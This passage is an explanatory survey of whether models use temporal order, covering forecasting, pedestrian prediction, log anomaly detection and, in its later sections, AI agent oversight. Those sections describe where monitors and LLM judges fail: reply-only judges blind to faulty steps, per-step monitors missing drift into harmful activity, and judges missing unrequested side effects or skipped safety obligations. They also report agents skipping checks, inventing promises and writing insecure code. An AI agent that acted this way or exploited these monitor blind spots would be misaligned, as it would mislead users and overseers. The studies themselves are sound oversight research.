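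FEDformer and Autoformer lost nothing from shuffling because they weren't using the order of the values, although that order contained useful information. On this dataset, repeating the last value gives an error of 0.081, half of FEDformer's 0.161 with the window in its proper order. By the estimate above, even a model that sees the values without their order could reach about 0.13.

A random walk also explains why shuffling hurts the linear model less when it forecasts further ahead. Shuffling raised its error by 66% for 96-day forecasts but by only 2% for 720-day forecasts, because uncertainty about the rate over the next two years is much larger than any mistake about today's rate.

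ETTh1 has a clearer daily rhythm, and repeating the last value gives a high error of 1.295. A full shuffle destroys the rhythm, but swapping the halves of a 96-hour window moves each reading by exactly two days, so its time of day stays the same. The swap raised no model's error by more than 9%. It is therefore a weak test of order on data with a daily cycle.

Informer hardly reacted to either change, but its error on ordered ETTh1 data was more than twice FEDformer's. Like the video model VIOLET on before-or-after questions, it had little to lose. (The average drops that the paper prints for Informer appear to be swapped between the two datasets.)

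### Why the linear model lost more

The linear model has a separate weight for each position in the window, so when a shuffle moves yesterday's value into last week's position, that value inevitably gets the wrong weight. A transformer, by contrast, may never learn to use its positional encodings.

Zeng and colleagues go further and argue that self-attention inevitably loses information about time because it is permutation-invariant. Their own ETTh1 results are hard to reconcile with this claim. In forecasts of the next 96 hours, shuffling roughly doubled the error of both FEDformer (2.0 times) and the linear model (2.1 times).

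FEDformer doesn't seem to get the order from its positional encodings either. On a road traffic dataset, removing them lowered its error from 0.597 to 0.587, while Informer's rose from 0.719 to 1.035. FEDformer breaks the series into frequencies, and that processing depends on the order of the values even without positional encodings.

A model can also depend on order while making little use of recent events. Zeng and colleagues tested FEDformer on predicting the same 720 hours of electricity use from a window that ended 96 hours earlier than usual. The model's error rose only from 0.251 to 0.265. For forecasts this long, it seems to rely more on the series' repeating pattern than on the latest readings.

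### Language models as forecasters

Several teams have tried to apply language models' skill with word sequences to sequences of numbers. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods, Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll, which are built on GPT-2 or LLaMA. They removed the language model from each, or replaced it with one small attention layer or transformer block, and trained the rest as before. They compared the versions on 13 datasets with two error measures, giving 26 comparisons per method. At least one of the simpler versions beat the original in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll.

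If the language model had contributed an understanding of order, removing it should have made the forecasts less sensitive to shuffling. These are the increases in error when the whole window was in random order:

| Method | ETTh1, with language model | ETTh1, without | Illness, with language model | Illness, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 51.8% | 56.0% | 99.0% | 76.5% |
| OneFitsAll | 62.1% | 58.6% | 86.2% | 68.9% |
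| CALF | 50.5% | 56.2% | 113.0% | 118.0% |

On ETTh1, the language model made almost no difference to how much shuffling hurt the forecasts. Tan and colleagues conclude that methods with language models were no more vulnerable to shuffling than those without. That conclusion doesn't fit the Illness dataset of weekly figures on flu-like illness, where shuffling hurt Time-LLM more than it hurt any of its three simplified versions. But the dataset covers only 966 weeks, so this is weak evidence that the language model has a special ability to use order.

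The forecasters in the study depend heavily on order, since shuffling the input raised their errors by at least half, but they don't need a language model to use it. Without one, the method passes its encoded input straight to a final layer, and a layer with separate weights for separate positions registers order in the same way as Zeng and colleagues' linear model.

Kuciński, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2024), in *tsGT*, aimed to answer the 2022 criticism of transformers. Their model is an ordinary decoder-only transformer, the type behind most language models. It represents each value as three digits and predicts them one at a time. Shuffling its input raised the average absolute error from 0.057 to 0.283 on electricity use, from 0.114 to 0.590 on traffic and from 0.056 to 0.210 on weather. The model also forecast these three datasets more accurately than DLinear, one of the 2022 linear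 models.

So a general-purpose transformer can depend strongly on the order of a series. But Kuciński and colleagues predicted only 24 steps ahead, and the latest values matter more at that range than at 96 or 720 steps. They also left out the exchange-rate dataset, where shuffling had made no difference to the earlier transformers.

*From Images to Signals* (2025) uses large image models to classify time series and tests them on shuffled input. Shuffling cut accuracy by 81%, to 17.1%, on a set of gestures and by 85%, to 15.1%, on spoken Arabic digits. A version without the image model still got 48.5% of the shuffled digits right, so the image model either relied more on order or coped less well with scrambled input.

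By contrast, *Large language models surpass domain-specific architectures for antepartum electronic fetal monitoring analysis* (2025) reports that Llama-8B, reading fetal monitoring data as text, did almost as well with shuffled data (AUC 0.813) as with ordered data (0.849). It kept about 90% of its margin over chance (0.5), while a convolutional network fell from 0.824 to 0.675 and kept 54%. The shuffled data must therefore contain much of the diagnostic information, and some of the convolutional network's loss probably came from shuffling disrupting its processing rather than removing information.

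Neither result applies directly to forecasting, because a forecast has to continue the series from where it ends, whereas a diagnosis can depend on the mix of values in a recording.

### Velocity as a snapshot

The usual baseline for predicting where a pedestrian will go is as plain as repeating the last exchange rate. It assumes that the person keeps walking at the same speed in the same direction:

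position(t) = current position + velocity × t

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) showed in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* that the constant velocity model could outperform the best neural networks of the time. They concluded that a pedestrian's motion history is irrelevant to the forecast and that interactions between people are too complex to predict.

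The word "irrelevant" needs some care, because velocity is itself a piece of history and can't be calculated from a single position. Suppose a camera records a walker at 9.5 metres along a street and, 0.4 seconds later, at 10.0 metres. The walker is moving at 1.25 metres per second and should reach 16.0 metres after another 4.8 seconds. If the two positions were swapped, the same calculation would put the walker at 9.5 metres, heading back, and predict 3.5 metres.

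If a snapshot is a position, then the constant-velocity model needs two snapshots and their order. If the tracking system records velocity alongside position, one snapshot is enough, because an earlier calculation has already put the motion into it. What Schöller and colleagues call irrelevant is the track before that. In the notation of the information ladder, their claim is that

I(future path; earlier track | current position and velocity)

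is close to zero, or at least too small for the networks to exploit. It doesn't follow that a pedestrian forecast needs no temporal dynamics. A single-frame baseline for video removes nearly all motion, while a constant-velocity baseline keeps the most useful part of it.

According to Schöller and colleagues, the networks also learned static regularities of the places in their training data, which made them perform worse in new places. Similarly, some video models recognise the swimming pool instead of the swimmer.

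Knowing a place helps when the place stays the same and the forecast reaches further ahead. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) presents a model that groups past walks and learns the points where people change course. Its predictions included the walker's final destination 95% of the time, compared with 39% for a constant-velocity model. But this measure favors a model that can predict several destinations at once, and the gain may come from knowing the usual routes rather than from using more of this walker's track.

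*MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), on planning for robots that move among people, still uses the formula to predict pedestrians on straight paths. For people walking in circles, it assumes a constant turning rate instead, so the current state again includes the motion.

### Which inputs the predictors use

*You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) measured how much each input contributes to the predictions of pedestrian models. On the standard benchmarks, the leading models used only the past track of the person whose path they were predicting, although designers of such models have often credited their results partly to reasoning about how people react to one another. On data with richer social interaction, the same models made some use of information about other people.

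*Who Walks With You Matters* (2024) shows a similar pattern in a later model. Among the paper's examples, the social interaction feature contributed most in one from professional basketball, where players constantly respond to one another. As with video benchmarks, a model may make little use of an input because the test data rarely require it.

These attributions compare one person's track with everyone else's. They don't show how much of the track a model needs, or whether it uses anything beyond the final velocity. A model's reaction to other people isn't necessarily temporal either, since it could be based on where everyone is standing now.

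The same issue arises in open-loop tests of self-driving cars, which compare a planner's proposed path with what a human driver did next. The plan never moves the car, so its mistakes have no consequences. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that a planner can match the state of the art on such tests using only the car's ego status (its own current motion, such as speed and heading), without seeing the road.

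The paper answers the question in its title "yes" for the test and "no" for driving. It attributes this partly to imbalance in nuScenes, the dataset that most of these planners use. If cars in the data mostly continue their current motion, a planner that does the same will score well, however badly it handles rare events such as a child in the road.

Ego status can also reveal a decision that the planner should be making. If the car is already slowing down, its human driver has probably seen a reason to stop. The planner can then score well by continuing to brake, even if it never detected that reason, much as a model can name the outcome of a clip from its last frame. A closed-loop test, in which the car follows the planner's decisions, removes much of this help because no human brakes first.

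### Counting log messages or following them

Computer systems log what they do, and engineers use models to find the stretches where something went wrong. A parser usually strips out the details first, so that "Verification succeeded for block 498" becomes the template "Verification succeeded for \*". Engineers then group the messages by task or into windows of a fixed length or duration.

The simplest detectors then count how often each template occurs. A log with the messages open, write, close and one with open, close, write both have the counts 1, 1, 1. A detector that uses only these counts can't detect that the second log records a write to a file after it was closed.

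Sequence detectors keep the order. Le and Zhang (2022), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, describe how one of the best known, DeepLog, works. It trains a recurrent network on normal logs to predict the next message from the preceding ones, and flags a log when the real message violates the prediction. DeepLog should catch a write after a close if it has learned that this never happens. (Log studies, including this one, also discuss "shuffling" in another sense, the random assignment of logs to training and test sets. That can leak future events into training, but it leaves the order within each log alone.)

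Wu, Li and Khomh (2024), in *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?*, built a transformer with interchangeable inputs to find out what order contributes. One version receives only an encoding of each message's meaning. With no position information or causal mask, it treats a log as an unordered collection of messages. Other versions add each message's position or the time since the first message. Wu and colleagues trained each version separately, so the comparison doesn't require giving a model scrambled input it has never seen.

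They used four public datasets. HDFS comes from a distributed file system, and BGL, Spirit and Thunderbird come from supercomputers. The table gives F1 scores, with 1 as a perfect score, and includes a decision tree that receives only message counts:

| Dataset | Decision tree, counts | Transformer, no order | With position | With elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.992 |
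| BGL | 0.612 | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.984 |
| Spirit | 0.981 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 0.955 |
| Thunderbird | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.988 |

Adding position information changed the score by at most 0.006 in either direction, and adding elapsed time lowered it slightly on every dataset. Wu and colleagues conclude that most anomalies in these datasets have little to do with the order of events. The scores support this conclusion, since a bag of events that scores 0.97 or more leaves hardly any room for order to help.

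A sequence model can beat a counting model without using order, as the results on BGL show. The transformer does far better there than the decision tree, but it does just as well without any information about order. Even when Wu and colleagues replaced each message's meaning with an arbitrary code, the unordered transformer scored 0.919. Its advantage must come from something other than order, perhaps from handling logs of very different lengths.

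A transformer that received only the elapsed times scored 0.772 on HDFS but only 0.192 on Spirit. The HDFS score may reflect the number of messages in each log more than their timing, since a list of times also reveals that number. Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026), in *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs*, note that detectors that use only length have done well on HDFS.

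### Deleting a message or moving it

*ContraLog* (Dietz, Klede and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons for finding a log suspicious. The model is trained only on normal logs. Its message score measures how far a message is from the nearest one in a sample of that training data, ignoring the messages around it. For the context score, the model hides one message at a time, predicts it from the others and measures how far off the prediction was.

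Half the logs in each test set were anomalous, so a detector that flagged everything would get an F1 of 66.7 out of 100. Against that figure, the two scores look like this:

| Score used | HDFS | BGL | Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most unusual single message | 69.6 | 97.3 | 97.5 |
| Average context score | 79.3 | 36.2 | 38.8 |
| All scores combined | 83.1 | 96.9 | 97.4 |

On the two supercomputer datasets, the detector can work from the most unusual message alone, and adding context improves the results very little. On HDFS, using single messages is barely better than flagging everything, so the detector has to use several messages together.

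An anomaly detector may use log messages without needing their order. Dietz and colleagues altered 2,500 normal HDFS logs. Moving one message by one place left the anomaly score low for most logs but raised it sharply for some. Deleting a message, duplicating one, or inserting one from another log usually raised the score a lot.

The structure of HDFS logs helps explain this. In a typical normal log, the system writes a block of data to three machines, producing three messages about receiving the block, six about finishing and confirming the transfer, and three about updating the index. A missing message changes these counts, but two neighbouring messages from different machines can plausibly arrive in either order, so a model trained on normal logs may learn to treat a swap as normal.

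The comparison is imperfect because deleting a message also shifts every later one forward by a place, so the model could be reacting partly to changed positions. It also compares the smallest possible change in order, moving a message one place, with the removal of a whole event. But results from simple message counts support the same interpretation. A one-class support vector machine, which learns the normal range of message counts, reached an F1 of 79.0 on HDFS after tuning with some labelled logs, compared with 75.6 for DeepLog and 83.1 for ContraLog.

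### Labels that leave no role for order

For the supercomputer logs, the weak effect of order follows almost directly from how people labelled them. Engineers marked each line as normal or anomalous, and researchers later grouped the lines into windows. Under the rule that Dietz and colleagues use, a window counts as anomalous if any line in it does. With yᵢ = 1 for an anomalous line and 0 for a normal one, the label of a window with M lines is

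Y = max(y₁, …, y_M)

A maximum doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. If each line's label also depends only on its text, then the bag of messages determines Y, the order term I(Y; order | B) is zero, and no sequence model could gain from order on such data. Order could help only if engineers had labeled the same text differently depending on what came before it.

Nyyssölä and colleagues found that one can push this further and drop the other lines altogether. One of their detectors counts the terms in a line that never occurred in clean training data. It did very well on Spirit, Thunderbird and a fourth supercomputer dataset, Liberty, and poorly on HDFS. They describe the supercomputer logs as completely dependent on spotting new messages. (In Spirit, two thirds of the lines carry the anomaly label, which led them to ask whether "anomaly" is the right word.)

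The labelling rule can't explain the result for HDFS, where each label applies to a whole log. The order of events could have mattered there, but the unordered transformer still scored 0.995. Missing messages, extra messages and errors that occur only in faulty logs are apparently enough to identify nearly all the anomalies.

The results of these studies therefore apply more to four or five old datasets than to faults in general. Wu and colleagues ask for new datasets with other kinds of anomaly. To test whether models use order, such a dataset would need logs with identical message counts but different labels, like the two runs in which an agent backs up a folder before or after deleting it. Labelling each step of an agent's run separately would recreate the problem with the supercomputer logs.

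## What does an overseer miss when it sees only one step or the result?

The single-frame baseline has a direct counterpart in agent oversight. One overseer judges a run from a snapshot, such as the agent's final reply, the last screenshot or a single tool call, and another judges it from the whole trajectory. The multi-step gain is the difference in their accuracy. Mohammadi (2026) points out in *trajectory-judge* that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, which is why the record of its actions matters.

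### A support desk with known faults

To measure what an overseer misses, an experimenter has to know which runs are faulty. Human labels are expensive and contain errors, so Mohammadi simulated a customer-support desk and inserted the faults deliberately.

A script handles each refund request correctly in six steps. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund or escalates the case, and replies. The simulation doesn't enforce this procedure, so it will pay a refund even if the eligibility check never happened. A second program changes one step of a correct run and replays it, so every faulty run has a "clean parent", the correct run it was made from.

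The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults. Five judges assess them:

- Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight language model, with only the request and the final reply
- the same model with every step, and instructions to check each one against the procedure
- a majority vote over three attempts by that step-checking judge
- a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same step-checking instructions
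- a program that applies eight fixed rules

The table shows results for the first two judges. Paired discrimination, given in percentage points, is the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share of their clean parents it flags.

| Fault | The changed step | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge, faults flagged | Reply-only judge, paired discrimination | Step-checking judge, paired discrimination |
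|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0 | +100 |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a product that doesn't exist | No | 34% | 0 | +100 |
| Skipped check | Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | +100 |
| Ignored result | Refunds the full price despite a restocking fee | No | 76% | 0 | +100 |
| Early stop | Sends a holding message and does nothing more | Yes | 100% | +66 | +96 |
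| Unsupported claim | Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +16 | +18 |

### Why flagging a fault isn't detecting it

The reply-only judge flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged 33% of the clean ones.

In 125 runs, the fault changed neither the reply nor the outcome, meaning that the customer still got the right refund or escalation. The judge flagged 43% of these runs. It received exactly the same text for each run as for its clean parent, so it also flags 43% of the parents. Its paired discrimination is therefore 43 − 43 = 0, meaning that its flags don't distinguish the faulty runs from the clean ones. Mohammadi compared the judge's verdicts on 151 pairs with identical replies, and the verdicts matched in every pair.

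How often the judge flagged a clean run depended on the kind of case. It flagged 13 of the 17 that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent rightly escalated because the refund period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Skipped checks and ignored results occur only in cases where a refund is due, which the judge tends to flag even when the run is clean. That is why it appears to catch about three quarters of these faults. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of each of the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, and its paired discrimination was still zero.

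Sorting faults by their consequences doesn't solve the problem. The judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome and 45% of those that didn't. Subtracting the rates at which it flagged the clean parents leaves 39 and 5 percentage points, and all of that excess comes from the two faults that change the reply.

Llama 3.1 8B is a more extreme case. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including 99% of the faulty ones, and its paired discrimination was −1 point. Like the paired videos in *TimeBlind*, the clean parents stop a model from scoring well by favouring one answer.

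### Checking the steps and checking the reply

The step-checking judge flagged all 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. But 100 clean runs are too few to show that the judge is safe to rely on, since its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only 55% of its alarms would be correct.

The judge also rarely verified the reply. The unsupported claims were four invented sentences, and the judge flagged one of them, about an apology voucher, all 8 times it appeared. It flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, the reply mentioned cancelling a subscription that appeared nowhere else in the record. The judge went through the six steps, found them correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. It had the evidence needed to reject the claim but didn't compare the reply with that evidence.

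The two Qwen judges differ in their instructions as well as their evidence, so Mohammadi also tested the other two combinations:

| Evidence | Instruction | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 0 | +46 | 23% |
| Reply only | Check each step | −1 | +49 | 16% |
| All steps | Judge the reply | +69 | +60 | 0% |
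| All steps | Check each step | +100 | +53 | 0% |

When an error in the steps leaves the reply unchanged, a model that sees only the reply can't detect the error, whatever its instructions. When the model also sees the steps, its instructions affect what it catches. When told to judge the reply, it still caught every refund made without a check or for the wrong amount, but it caught only 6 of the 50 runs that used a wrong tool.

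The advantage of seeing the steps also depends on which faults occur. Mohammadi designed two thirds of the injected faults to be invisible in the reply, and real agents may produce a different mix. In 60 runs by an agent based on Qwen2.5-14B, the rules and an outcome check found 13 faulty runs, all of them early stops. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these 13 runs and 18 of the other 47, while the step-checking judge flagged 6 and 4. Thirteen faulty runs are too few to rank the judges, and the labels miss two of the six fault types.

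### Scoring one action at a time

A monitor that checks each tool call separately also works from a snapshot. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, tested what such a monitor can detect when an agent uses only ordinary system tools. They used 108 pairs of runs. In each pair, the agent drifts from its task into harmful activity in one run and keeps to the task in the other. The runs average about five steps.

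He et al. used three language models to score every step on nine measures, such as how unpredictable a command looks or whether earlier observations support it. The best of the 27 combinations of model and measure reached an AUC of 73.5%, where guessing gives 50%. They then scored how far each action departed from the agent's role, the user's goal and the available evidence, and combined these scores over the run. This raised the AUC to between 97.5% and 98.9%, depending on the model. They conclude that no single step can show whether a run still matches the task the user authorised.

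The two figures are not directly comparable. The single-step test counts every step of a drifting run as bad, including harmless steps before the drift begins. If half of the drifting run's steps are harmless, even a perfect detector of harmful actions would have an AUC of only 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%, because it couldn't tell those steps from the steps of the paired run. The whole-run test doesn't have this limit, because one clearly harmful step is enough to identify the run.

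Several of the nine measures, including the best one, also used recent steps, so they weren't true snapshots. The whole-run score is the 95th percentile of the step scores, which in a five-step run is close to the maximum. The role score, which measures whether the current action fits the agent's duties, reached between 92% and 98% on its own when its step scores were combined this way. Much of the improvement may come from finding the worst step in each run rather than from relating the steps to one another.

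More of the record doesn't automatically help, either. In a second experiment, He and colleagues tested existing safety judges that received one step, three steps or the full record. All three had F1 scores near zero on runs in which the agent seemed to make progress without meeting the task's requirements, or continued after it had finished. (The judge with the full record also used a different method.)

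He and colleagues argue that a judge needs to know what the task requires. Their monitor first lists the requirements and then tracks which ones remain open. With GPT-4o, it reached an F1 of 98.4% on these failures in desktop tasks, where completion is usually visible. But its median F1 across three kinds of task and three models was only 18.2%. In tasks that are mostly reading and reasoning, the record often doesn't show whether the agent has met a requirement or is still checking its work.

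### The last screenshot

For an agent that operates a phone or computer, the obvious snapshot is the last screenshot. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs by phone agents and had people label each one as a success or a failure. They call the collection MobileJudgeBench. They then used the same judging instructions with either the final screenshot or up to 48 screenshots from the run:

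| Judge | Final screenshot | Up to 48 screenshots | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 83.8% | 90.8% | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.5% | 90.9% | 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | 86.0% | 5.5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 82.7% | 84.9% | 2.2 |

A judge that always answered "success" would get 53%, so most of the improvement over that baseline comes from the final screenshot. The extra screenshots can help when an agent completes the task and then moves to another screen.

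A judge can overlook earlier evidence even when it has access to it. Wang and colleagues examined 48 runs that at least four of five other judging methods got wrong when using GPT-5-mini. The most common cause, in 12 runs, was relying too much on the last screenshot and overlooking an earlier success. Only two of the five methods receive the last screenshot without other frames or a full text record of the screens, so in each of those 12 runs, at least two methods with more evidence made the same mistake.

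The last screenshot is far less useful in *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026). People recorded themselves carrying out pairs of closely related instructions on a computer, and the benchmark creates failures by matching a recording with the other instruction in its pair. In one example, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows a person drawing a pentagon, then recolouring and exporting the logo as requested. The median recording has 121 steps.

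A judge given the instruction and the final screenshot had a balanced accuracy of 49.1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 50%. The judge accepted 41% of the correct recordings and 43% of the incorrect ones. When it was given the instruction and a log of the actions, but no screenshots, its balanced accuracy was 57.7%. Lù and colleagues don't give a score for the full record in this comparison, so the gain from seeing all the steps is unknown.

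The difference between the two benchmarks makes sense because when a phone agent fails, the task is often visibly unfinished, while a swapped recording shows finished work. The detail that makes the recording wrong may never appear on the last screen.

Even judges with the full record make many errors on these long runs. The best one, GPT-5.5 with tools for opening the log and individual screenshots, had a balanced accuracy of 92.6% on the easier items but 80.9% on the 528 harder ones. Judges had particular trouble recognising harmful side effects. In one recording, a person completes the requested project-management work but also posts an unrequested update to an all-staff channel. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted this run, while GPT-5.5 rejected it.

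Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected the run and correctly named the problem in only 24% of cases with side effects, compared with 73% for misunderstandings and 78% for critical mistakes. It may have rejected more of the runs with side effects but labeled the problem as something else. The recordings come from people who completed a coherent task, so they don't include the loops, crashes and gradual drift of real agents.

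### Duties left undone

Some failures involve no faulty step. For example, an agent may have good reason to use a secret key but then fail to delete its copy. Every action in the record is acceptable, but the deletion is missing. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a required safety action like this deletion an obligation.

Researchers looked at coding agents whose programs worked but might not be secure. With GLM-5.3 as the agent's model, 57% of the runs left an obligation unfulfilled and 30% contained a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 46% and 34%. Another language model assigned these labels, and the boundary between the categories is loose. For example, one agent added persistent login to a website without making the server reject expired sessions. This could count as an unfulfilled obligation, because a check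 is missing, or as a forbidden action, because the code is insecure.

For a more careful test, two engineers reviewed 120 runs with unfulfilled obligations and 120 runs on the same tasks without any. Claude Opus 4.8 found 49.0% of the unfulfilled obligations, the most of any existing model. No existing model gave a complete and correct list for more than 10% of the runs with unfulfilled obligations.

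Noticing that something was missing was much easier than listing everything that was missing. Claude Opus 4.8 reported at least one obligation in 93% of the runs that had any and in 21% of the runs that had none, a difference of 72 percentage points. This comparison resembles paired discrimination, but the runs are less closely matched because the clean runs are new attempts at the same tasks, not copies with one change.

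Feng and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 40,000 synthetic runs, and it found 57.5% of the obligations. When they gave the model's list to a coding agent that was about to finish, the agent completed 15.1% of tasks securely, up from 6.5%.

Models found a smaller share of a run's obligations when the first one arose long before the end. Averaged over five models, the share fell from 42.8% when at most four actions followed the first obligation to 25.5% when more than sixteen did. Distance may not be the only cause, because runs with many obligations are more likely to have an early one, and the share also fell from 58.3% for runs with one obligation to 23.6% for runs with five.

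### When the end state is enough

A person who asks an agent to book a table mostly wants the booking, and usually doesn't care which app menus the agent opened to make it. The judging instructions in MobileJudgeBench reflect this by having the model ignore the path and judge the result.

The end state also contains more than the last screenshot or reply. In the support-desk test, a program that checked the refund records would catch all 125 faults with a wrong outcome, including 75 that can't be seen in the reply. It would miss the 175 faults that leave the outcome correct. Inspecting the right folder could likewise uncover a forgotten copy of a secret key, even though no action in the log looks wrong.

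Such checks can be more reliable than a language-model judge that sees the full record. For some of the phone tasks, Wang and colleagues used programs that examined the phone's state after the run. The programs agreed with human labels 94.6% of the time, compared with 92.2% for the best language-model judge in that comparison. Agents trained with the programs' results as rewards reached a success rate of 54.6% on easy tasks, compared with 45.4% for agents trained with that judge's ratings. But someone has to write a separate check for each task.

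A rule that requires a fixed procedure can also penalise acceptable runs. Mohammadi tried one that required the script's exact sequence of steps. It caught every wrong-tool fault without flagging a clean run, but it flagged 27 of the 47 real agent runs that the other rules had passed. Most of these had escalated more than once or without an eligibility check, which the written procedure requires only before a refund.

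In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) score an agent's process and outcome separately. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. An agent that buys the product along with an unrequested warranty also fails on outcome, because the user wouldn't accept the result.

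Longer records also take more time and tokens to check. The step-checking judge at the support desk took 10.4 seconds per run, three times as long as the reply-only judge, and the majority vote took 30.2 seconds without a measurable gain. The phone judge, using GPT-5-mini, used about 1,000 tokens for the final screenshot and 3,500 for the longer sequence. GPT-5.5 used about 514,000 tokens per run on AgentHorizon, at a cost of about $0.40.

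The evidence that long records distract a judge is weaker. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the phone runs fell from 90.8% to 86.7% when Wang and colleagues raised the limit from 48 screenshots to 192 and lowered their resolution to compensate. But only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the lower resolution must explain most of the fall. On AgentHorizon's harder items, GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% when it received the whole run at once and 80.9% when it chose what to open (about 12 screenshots per run). But the screenshots were also smaller when it received the whole run, and Qwen 3.6 27B scored higher with the whole run (77.6%) than when it chose what to open (70.4%).

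Rosset and colleagues try to give their verifier enough evidence without overloading it. The verifier writes a list of success criteria, rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines only the most relevant ones. On 140 runs, it accepted 1% of the failures, while two earlier judges using the same language model accepted 7% and 10%. It still rejected 32% of the successes, compared with 44% and 57% for the earlier judges. Rosset and colleagues credit the selection of screenshots, but the earlier judges had no explicit criteria, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

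### More steps or their order?

As with video, a judge that does better with the full record than with a snapshot has benefited from seeing multiple steps, but it may not have used their order.

For the support-desk faults, the bag of steps would be enough. An eligibility check that never happened is missing from the record in any order, and a refund of the wrong amount still conflicts with the authorised amount after a shuffle. An invented promise has no support in the observations, however they are arranged. A perfect reader could therefore detect all six faults without knowing which step came first. (Mohammadi's judge received the steps in order, so its perfect score on four of the faults doesn't show whether it used that order.)

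The same is true of the pentagon, which appears in some of the screenshots whatever their order. A missing deletion is usually visible without the order too, because the record contains a step that copies the key and no step that removes it. The overseer needs the order if the agent copies the key twice and deletes it once. A copy remains if the deletion came between the two copying steps, but not if it came after both. Tests of whether overseers use order need runs like these, which have the same steps but different correct verdicts.

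## Do overseers use the order of an agent's actions, and how can that be tested?

A detector that reads an agent's steps in sequence can do much better than one that averages them, but this doesn't prove that it uses their order. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) compared several detectors on 1,000 sound runs and 836 faulty ones. GPT-5 had made each faulty run by inserting one to three wrong steps into a sound run. Every step first became an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

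| Detector | What it does with the steps | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Averages them and looks for outliers | 0.53 |
| One-class support vector machine | Averages them and looks for outliers | 0.55 |
| Variational autoencoder | Averages them and looks for outliers | 0.69 |
| Matching model | Compares the run with the task | about 0.82 |
| Trajectory Guard | Reads them in order, compares them with the task and tries to reproduce them | 0.92 |

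Two of the averaging detectors did worse than flagging every run, which would give an F1 of 0.63, and the third did only slightly better. According to Advani, this is because averaging dilutes the few bad steps among the good ones.

Trajectory Guard uses a recurrent network, which reads one step at a time and updates a running summary. Training moves this summary toward the embedding of the right task and away from those of other tasks. A second network reconstructs the original steps from the summary, and a large error suggests the run is unusual.

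The averaging detectors don't receive the task, so they can't detect when a sensible step belongs to a different task. The detectors also differ in their embeddings and training goal, so the rise from 0.69 to 0.92 can't be attributed to the order of the actions.

Detecting the faults doesn't require order either. In one example, an agent for a telephone company checks roaming charges, adds international calling, upgrades a phone and transfers a landline. The faulty version swaps the middle two steps, but it also adds a search for new apps and a check for tower maintenance. An overseer that saw the actions without their order could reject this version for the extra steps, or just for its length.

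Advani also trained Trajectory Guard on each goal separately. It scored 0.82 when trained only to match runs to tasks and 0.75 when trained only to reproduce the steps. The earlier matching model also scored 0.82, although Trajectory Guard reads the steps in order, so the improvement to 0.92 seems to come from adding the second goal. Learning to reproduce the steps could teach the model which steps usually follow which, but an inserted step is also hard to reproduce because of its content, and long runs are harder to reproduce than short ones. Advani didn't test the model on sound runs with their steps shuffled, which would help to separate these explanations.

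### Counts, transitions and states

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Automata from Agent Traces*. They reduced each step of a run to the name of its activity, such as "search", "edit" or "submit", and tried to predict whether the run failed. The table shows the AUC of the same simple classifier with different inputs on two sets of coding-agent runs, where guessing would give 0.5.

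| Input | SWE-agent | SWE-smith |
|---|---|---|
| How often each activity occurs | 0.702 | 0.685 |
| How often each activity directly follows each other one | 0.699 | 0.685 |
| Run statistics, such as length and repetition | 0.757 | 0.662 |
| All of the above | 0.771 | 0.686 |
| Features of the automaton's states | 0.790 | 0.688 |

The first row uses only the bag of activities, which ignores order. The second predicted failure no better than the first, even though it records which activity comes right after which and so would distinguish a backup before a deletion from one after it.

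The last row comes from an automaton, a map of the states a run can be in and the moves between them. Cho and colleagues merge all moments with the same latest activity, so the automaton has one state per activity, plus a starting state. The number of visits to the "edit" state is therefore the number of edits. The state features also include the average length of the messages and the error rate for each activity, and neither changes when the steps are reordered.

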